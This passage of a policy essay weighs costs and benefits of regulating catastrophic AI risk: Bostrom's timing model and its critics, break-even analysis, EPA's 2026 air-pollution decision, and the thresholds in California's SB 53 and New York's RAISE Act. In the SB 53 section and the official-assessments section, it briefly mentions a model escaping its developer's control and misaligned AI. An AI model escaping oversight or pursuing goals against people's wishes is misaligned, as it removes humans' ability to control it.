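In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. Waiting then achieves more than waiting earlier, so Bostrom favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before releasing it widely. He warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret military projects or countries with weaker rules, or turn into a permanent ban. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

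People would also disagree about the best launch date. Someone who is eighty or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy twenty-year-old probably will. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch.

### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and says nothing about consent. He writes in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. He also doubts that the model describes what people want. He suspects that most people would reject the question as absurd if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of a thousand years.

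That last objection matters most for cost-benefit analysis, which is supposed to rest on people's own preferences. The VSL comes from small risks in lives of ordinary length, so it doesn't measure how much anyone would pay for a nine-hundredth year, or whether they would risk the next forty to get it. Häggström's guess about the answers isn't evidence either, since he hasn't carried out a survey.

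Another critic, commenting on a forum version of the paper, argues that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. This is only partly right, because Bostrom's simplest model requires at least a 3% chance of success, which would have ruled out most of the hopes that earlier generations had. But a 4% chance would have been enough, and few people would want their government to gamble everything on those odds.

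Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from one moral view and doesn't hold that it is correct. He added that governments already spend much more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. If the model gave even a little weight to future generations, the optimal delay would be longer, provided that waiting lowered the risk.

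### What a one-year delay would cost

A simpler calculation, without thousand-year lives, assumes that AI would cut American deaths by some percentage and that a new rule delays this benefit by one year. At Jones's death rate of 1%, about 3.3 million of 330 million Americans die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, the delay would result in about 330,000 additional deaths.

Suppose the delay also lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By Shulman and Thornley's method, that prevents 181,500 expected American deaths if the catastrophe is Event C, which kills five in nine people, and 330,000 if it kills everyone. If AI would have cut deaths by more than 5.5% for Event C, or more than 10% for extinction, the delay leads to more expected deaths than it prevents.

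| Cut in deaths from AI | Deaths caused by a one-year delay | Cut in Event C risk needed to balance | Cut in extinction risk needed to balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33,000 | 0.018pp | 0.01pp |
| 5.5% | 181,500 | 0.1pp | 0.055pp |
| 10% | 330,000 | 0.18pp | 0.1pp |
| 50% | 1.65 million | 0.9pp | 0.5pp |

Jones's second model gives a similar result for the last row. When *η* is 2 and the starting risk is small, delaying both 10% growth and the halved death rate by a year does as much harm as raising the risk of extinction by about 0.64 percentage points. The delay in growth alone accounts for less than a third of that harm.

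A delay could achieve such a cut only if the danger is large enough. If the risk of extinction is 5%, the delay would need to remove a tenth of it to balance a halving of deaths. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk through 2100 was 0.38%, so by their estimate even removing all of it would not be enough.

A delay would cost less than the table shows, for several reasons. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI saved someone who then lived another nine years, HHS's life-year method would value those years at about a third of the VSL. Catastrophes would kill people of all ages, so the balance point for Event C would rise from a 5.5% cut in deaths to about 16%. This adjustment would be smaller if AI made old people young again, as Bostrom hopes.

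Medicines also take years to reach patients. Bostrom notes that new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then spread around the world, so AI systems just short of superintelligence would be unlikely to lower death rates quickly. If trials determined how soon treatments arrived, delaying AI by a year would delay treatment by less than a year. If the benefits came ten years after the danger, discounting at 3% would reduce their value by about a sixth, even if the VSL grew as HHS expects.

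The type of rule matters as well. A ban on training any larger model might hold up drug discovery, whereas a safety test for the few most powerful general systems might hardly affect it. Two rules with the same effect on catastrophic risk could therefore lead to very different numbers of deaths from delayed treatments, and a delay that doesn't make AI safer causes such deaths without any safety benefit to offset them.

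### Deaths from lower incomes

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies another argument to AI, that regulation causes deaths by making people poorer. Someone with less money may put off seeing a doctor or keep driving an old car with worn brakes. If a rule lowers incomes enough, these small changes could cause more deaths than the rule prevents.

The VSL can be used to estimate how many deaths a rule causes by making people poorer. Suppose that people would have spent 10 cents of each lost dollar on health and safety, which is plausible for a rich country. Suppose also that they buy safety up to the point where preventing one more death costs $14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's VSL. The rule then causes one death for every $142 million it costs.

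On these figures, the argument doesn't justify rejecting a rule that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by preventing deaths. Such a rule costs less than $14.2 million for each death it prevents, so it causes at most one death through lower incomes for every ten it prevents. Adding these deaths to the rule's dollar cost also counts some of the money twice, because that cost already includes what people would have spent on doctors and safer cars.

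Suppose that AI rules cost the United States 1% of GDP, or $310 billion a year. Lower incomes would cause about 2,200 deaths a year, which the rules would offset if they lowered the yearly risk of extinction by 0.0007 percentage points. An ordinary cost-benefit test is already about ten times as strict, because the rules would have to prevent about 21,800 expected deaths, a cut of 0.0066 points, to justify the $310 billion.

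The argument would matter more if a much smaller loss of income were enough to cause a death. If a $10 million loss were enough, the same rules would cause 31,000 deaths a year, more than the ordinary test requires them to prevent. Poor people die younger than rich people partly because illness stops people from earning, so comparing the two groups exaggerates the effect of income. The number of deaths also depends on who pays. A rule that raises prices for families who already skip medical care could cause many more deaths than one that reduces the profits of wealthy shareholders, which will probably cause few.

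## How regulators treat catastrophes they cannot quantify

Officials often have to decide whether to adopt a safety measure without a reliable probability of the disaster it would prevent. American and British guidance recommends some methods for these cases, including break-even analysis, which analysts have applied to an anti-terrorism rule. An agency can also leave an uncertain benefit out of its money totals, as EPA did with air pollution in 2026. For most catastrophic risks, no agency starts an analysis.

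### What official guidance says about rare disasters

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is again the standard American guidance, as EPA (2026) notes in an analysis of new emission limits for gas turbines. The circular has no explicit discussion of catastrophic risk, which is why Phillips-Robins proposed adding one in 2022. Agencies have to rely on its general advice about uncertainty, which says they should report the whole range of possible results with their probabilities. A rule with yearly effects of $1 billion or more also needs a formal numerical analysis of the uncertainty. If an important benefit has not been given a money value, agencies should work out how large it would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost.

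Analysts who follow this advice normally compare expected values, so a 0.1% chance of losing half of all consumption counts the same as a certain loss of 0.05%. The 2023 version let agencies allow for people's aversion to risk, which makes almost no difference for ordinary rules. Several of the earlier models set risk aversion (*η*) at 2. At that level, people would pay only about 5% more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing 5% of consumption, the proportion of output lost in Event B. They would pay twice the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing half, and ten times the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing 90%.

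The 2023 version also gave more weight to distant disasters. Preventing a death a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as preventing one today at its 2% discount rate, but less than an eight-hundredth as much at the 2003 version's higher rate of 7%. The 2003 version lets agencies add a calculation with a lower rate when a rule affects future generations, but only to supplement the standard results. Returning to that version therefore lowered the value of preventing far-future disasters, though it changed little for a catastrophe expected within ten years.

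British guidance accounts for catastrophe in the discount rate. In the 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book, the standard rate of 3.5% includes one percentage point for "catastrophic risk", the chance that some event eliminates or radically changes a project's benefits. This includes the chance that new technology makes the project obsolete, so the figure isn't a forecast of disaster. If 1% were the yearly chance of a disaster, the chance over a century would be 63%, far above Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war combined.

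This treatment makes sense for a bridge, which is worth less if a war may destroy it, but it works badly for a programme meant to prevent the war, because the analyst takes the danger as fixed. If such a programme lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9%, and so the discount rate from 3.5% to 3.4%, a project that produced the same benefit every year indefinitely would be worth about 3% more. Every other lasting investment in the country would also gain value, and an analyst who used the standard rate would miss all of these gains.

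The Green Book tells officials to describe benefits that nobody can price and to weigh them alongside the money totals. It also advises calculating a "switching value", the British term for a break-even point, at which a change in one uncertain number would reverse the recommendation.

### Break-even analysis of a border rule

In 2008, the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule requiring people entering the United States by land or sea from Canada, Mexico and nearby countries to show a passport or another secure document. Many Americans had previously crossed by showing a driving licence or just saying they were citizens. One aim was to make it harder for terrorists to enter, but nobody could say how many attacks the rule would prevent.

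In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2008), Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of RAND calculated how much an anti-terrorism rule would have to reduce expected losses to justify its cost. They used a model that insurers use to price terrorism cover, which simulates many possible attacks and gives each a probability, and added a money value for deaths and injuries based on willingness to pay. The expected loss from terrorism in the United States was between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued the casualties. The rule would break even if it removed 7% to 13% of that loss, which implies a cost of about $350 million a year.

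If the true danger was half what the insurers' model implied, the rule would have to remove 14% to 26% of it. If the danger was twice as high, 3.5% to 6.6% would be enough. An official could then ask border experts whether document checks were likely to stop one attack in ten, which is hard to answer but easier than estimating what the rule is worth.

The result depends on an initial estimate of the danger. Without one, an analyst can only calculate how often the rule would have to prevent an attack of a given size to justify its cost. The table shows these frequencies for a rule that costs $350 million a year.

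| Loss from one attack | The rule breaks even if it prevents one attack every |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3 years |
| $10 billion | 29 years |
| $100 billion | 286 years |
| $1.55 trillion (the loss in Event B) | 4,400 years |

An agency that wants to justify a rule can assume a large attack, which makes the success rate the rule needs look tiny. The calculation doesn't show whether the rule would achieve even that. Terrorists who can't get through a border post may cross somewhere else. Similarly, if one AI company refuses to help someone with a virus, that person may turn to another company's model.

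RAND tried the same approach on AI in an October 2025 report, considering what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

### EPA's decision on air pollution

In its gas turbine analysis of January 2026, EPA decided to leave the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone out of its money totals. The rule was minor. EPA expected it to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 15 to 296 tons in 2032, according to Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm's commentary. A stricter version proposed in 2024 had included an estimate of up to $670 million in long-term health benefits, as E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reported, but the final version had no such estimate.

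EPA objected that single figures gave false precision and that most of the benefits claimed for many past rules came from reducing particles and ozone, even when the rules were aimed at something else. It also questioned whether cleaning air that already met national standards did any good.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), two economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, answer these points in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. They point out that EPA had published ranges for decades. Its software produces a range for both the number of deaths and their money value, and the agency gave separate estimates of deaths from particles based on two major studies. Expert panels had repeatedly reviewed these methods and found no safe level below which particles stop causing deaths. People who avoid a heart attack because a rule reduced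 a pollutant it didn't target are as well off as they would be if the rule had targeted that pollutant.

Hubbell and Krupnick also found that EPA held costs to a lower standard. The agency gave costs in dollars even though its analysis has six lines on how uncertain they are, ending with a statement that they may be too high. The guidance EPA was following, the 2003 Circular A-4, recommends responding to uncertainty with ranges and probabilities. Susan Dudley, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under George W. Bush, agreed that EPA had implied false precision in the past but thought this was no reason to stop quantifying health effects.

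Kip Viscusi, whose work helped to establish the VSL in American regulation, said that valuing expected lives saved at zero was "unprecedented". He told Daly, of the Associated Press, that abandoning such estimates would undermine the case for all health, safety and environmental rules. The EPA says it still considers health effects, but the legal scholar Richard Revesz thinks a harm described in words is easier to overlook when the costs are given in dollars, according to WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*.

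The decision has less legal effect than some critics suggest. Arnold & Porter explain that courts don't enforce the presidential orders behind impact analyses. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA can't consider cost when it sets national air quality standards. When it sets standards for new turbines, it compares the costs of different technologies but doesn't weigh them against the value of better health. A missing dollar figure therefore doesn't make a standard illegal, but it may still affect which rules an administration writes or repeals and how it defends them in public.

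### Uncertain benefits in air pollution and AI

Break-even analysis would have addressed EPA's concern about precision without dropping the benefits. The agency's 2024 standard for fine particles was expected to cost about $590 million in 2032. At a VSL of $11.7 million, roughly EPA's own figure in recent dollars, the standard breaks even if it prevents about 50 deaths that year. EPA had estimated that it would prevent between about 2,000 and 4,500. Even the lower estimate would have to be about forty times too high for the costs to exceed the benefits, so an official doesn't need to know the exact number.

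The same method is much less conclusive for AI, because the answer depends on how likely the disaster is without the rule. Suppose an AI safety rule also cost $590 million a year, and its only benefit was a lower chance of Event A, the disaster that kills a million Americans. At the US Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, the rule would break even if it lowered the yearly chance by about 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 24,000. If Event A has a 0.1% chance each year, the rule would have to remove about 4% of the risk, which a sensible rule might well do. If the yearly chance is one in 100,000, the rule couldn't break even by removing the risk entirely.

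EPA's high and low estimates for particles differ by a factor of about two, while the two groups' forecasts in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk differed by a factor of more than 150. If an agency waited until it was as confident in its AI models as EPA now wants to be in its pollution models, it would probably never put a value on an AI catastrophe. Companies subject to a safety rule could still estimate their costs from salaries and computing bills. The analysis would then show costs and no benefits, so repealing the rule would look like a pure gain.

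EPA's objection to counting benefits that a rule doesn't target would also cause problems for rules aimed at catastrophic risks. Better ventilation to protect against an engineered virus would also reduce ordinary flu, and stronger defences against AI-assisted hacking would prevent everyday fraud. These benefits are far easier to measure than the catastrophic ones and might cover most of the cost of some measures, so an agency that left them out would be discarding its best evidence.

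Smaller AI failures may in time provide some data. Jackson expects damaging incidents to become a normal part of using AI, drawing on Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Agencies could then count incidents and add up their costs, as they do with road crashes. These data would help agencies value rules against small failures, but would be much less useful for valuing rules against a disaster that kills a million people.

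### Why catastrophic risks rarely reach an analyst

Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that all these questions of method are secondary. A US agency first decides to write a rule, then analyses its costs and benefits. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the analysis and may ask for changes. Nobody has to analyse a decision to do nothing, and Livermore thinks governments add to catastrophic risk mostly by doing nothing.

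A system that only checks proposals would work well enough if agencies were always trying to regulate more. Livermore finds it a caricature to claim, as some economists have, that agencies do this because officials want bigger budgets and more power. A larger budget doesn't raise an agency head's salary the way higher profits raise a chief executive's, and new rules bring lawsuits, hearings and years of paperwork. Courts rarely force an agency to act when it has chosen not to.

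Livermore expects agencies to be especially passive about catastrophes. Responsibility is often split between many bodies, as it was for Covid-19, or assigned to none. In 2022, no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI as EPA had on climate change. Most of the people at risk can't vote because they live abroad or haven't been born. The chance of disaster in any one term of office may also be tiny even when the long-run danger is not. In Livermore's example, a yearly risk of one in a million comes to about 5% over 50,000 years but only one in 250,000 over a four-year presidency.

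Livermore proposes that the president order a Catastrophic Risk Review, led by OIRA. Officials from across the government would look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, including research funding and new laws as well as regulations, and the public could comment. Once they had dealt with the backlog of neglected risks, the review would become routine. Livermore wants Congress to provide extra money for it because OIRA is already short of staff.

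OIRA has taken the initiative before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies about a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to consider particular actions. In one, it encouraged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels showing the trans fat in food. Under Barack Obama, it told agencies to review their existing rules, and they found several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore admits that both efforts had modest results and may have drawn staff away from more valuable work.

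Phillips-Robins proposes something similar but would give agencies more of the work. Each agency with a relevant risk would send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of the risk's probability and size, and proposals for reducing it. Agencies would also stop dismissing risks merely because their probability fell below some arbitrary level. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

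Livermore is right that a better VSL would not by itself lead any agency to write an AI rule. But he also claims that, for almost every kind of catastrophic risk, the United States is failing to take available steps that would pass a cost-benefit test even with current methods, and he doesn't calculate this for any of them. Shulman and Thornley attempted the calculation, and their result for AI depended on an assumed reduction in risk. A review that covered AI would also have to assume a reduction. It could still be useful, because officials would have to state what reduction they expected and why, and outsiders could challenge them.

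EPA's decision also shows how fragile such a process would be. A president can create a review by executive order, and the next president can end it or tell analysts to leave out the uncertain benefits.

### Legal thresholds for AI catastrophes

State legislatures have passed the main American laws on catastrophic AI risk, and they set thresholds of harm without having to put a money value on that harm. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon,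 a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with thresholds of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, set its thresholds at "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

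The legal thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act each have two parts, a number of people and a dollar amount, and passing either one is enough. Dividing the dollars by the people gives $20 million per person for SB 53 and $10 million for the RAISE Act as first passed. Official American VSLs fall between these figures, but the thresholds are not legislators' estimates of the value of a life. A VSL is an exchange rate between money and lives, whereas setting a threshold with two alternative parts doesn't require anyone to be willing to exchange one for the other.

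The table shows how the two differ when applied to the same incidents. Its middle column uses Transportation's VSL and the department's rule that a serious injury counts as 10.5% of a death.

| Incident | Value of the harm | Above SB 53's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths | $724 million | Yes |
| 51 serious injuries | $76 million | Yes |
| $1.1 billion of property damage | $1.1 billion | Yes |
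| 40 deaths and $900 million of property damage | $1.47 billion | No |
| Event A | $14.2 trillion | Yes |

The fourth incident does more harm than any of the first three, but it is the only one below the threshold because the law doesn't add deaths and damage together. Event A is nearly 20,000 times as bad as the first incident, yet both are in the same legal category.

None of this is a serious fault in a transparency law. A developer needs to know which dangers its plan has to cover, and a simple threshold is easier to apply than a calculation. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the damage threshold, because the law punishes failures such as not publishing a plan or not reporting an incident, rather than charging companies for the expected harm. A legislature that wanted to tax risky models or make developers buy insurance would need a value that rose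 with the number of deaths.

The thresholds also don't specify a probability. British guidance on major industrial sites uses the same 50-death figure but attaches a frequency of once in 5,000 years. SB 53 requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so two companies could disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance counts.

Fifty deaths is also a very low threshold for a catastrophe compared with those in the research literature. Phillips-Robins reserves the word for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, and the global catastrophe that Shulman and Thornley consider would kill 5 billion. An incident just above California's threshold is closer in size to a bad rail crash. Analysts could value the deaths with ordinary methods, and adding a catastrophe-aversion premium would make little difference. They would still have to estimate how often AI would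 cause such an incident.

### Official assessments of AI rules

In 2022, Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment that tried to value controls on hostile or misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want. In its 2021 assessment of the proposed AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a company supplying a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance. It listed fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights among the benefits, but said it could not quantify them. The assessment was mostly about systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit and policing. Legislators added the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models later, during negotiations, so the Commission's figures don't cover those rules.

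In the United States, the executive orders that require impact analyses apply to federal agencies, not state legislatures. California and New York could therefore pass their laws without estimating what a catastrophe would cost or how much the laws would reduce the danger.

A break-even calculation for such a law would be quick. Suppose a law like SB 53 cost developers $50 million a year in staff time and paperwork, a figure chosen only for illustration. It would pay for itself if it prevented one incident with $1 billion of damage every 20 years. If it prevented no such incidents, it would have to lower the yearly chance of Event A by about 1 in 284,000. Someone who puts that chance at 0.1% a year would need to believe that publishing safety plans and reporting incidents removes about a three-hundredth of the danger. If the estimate were one in a million, preventing the smaller incidents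 alone would have to justify the law.
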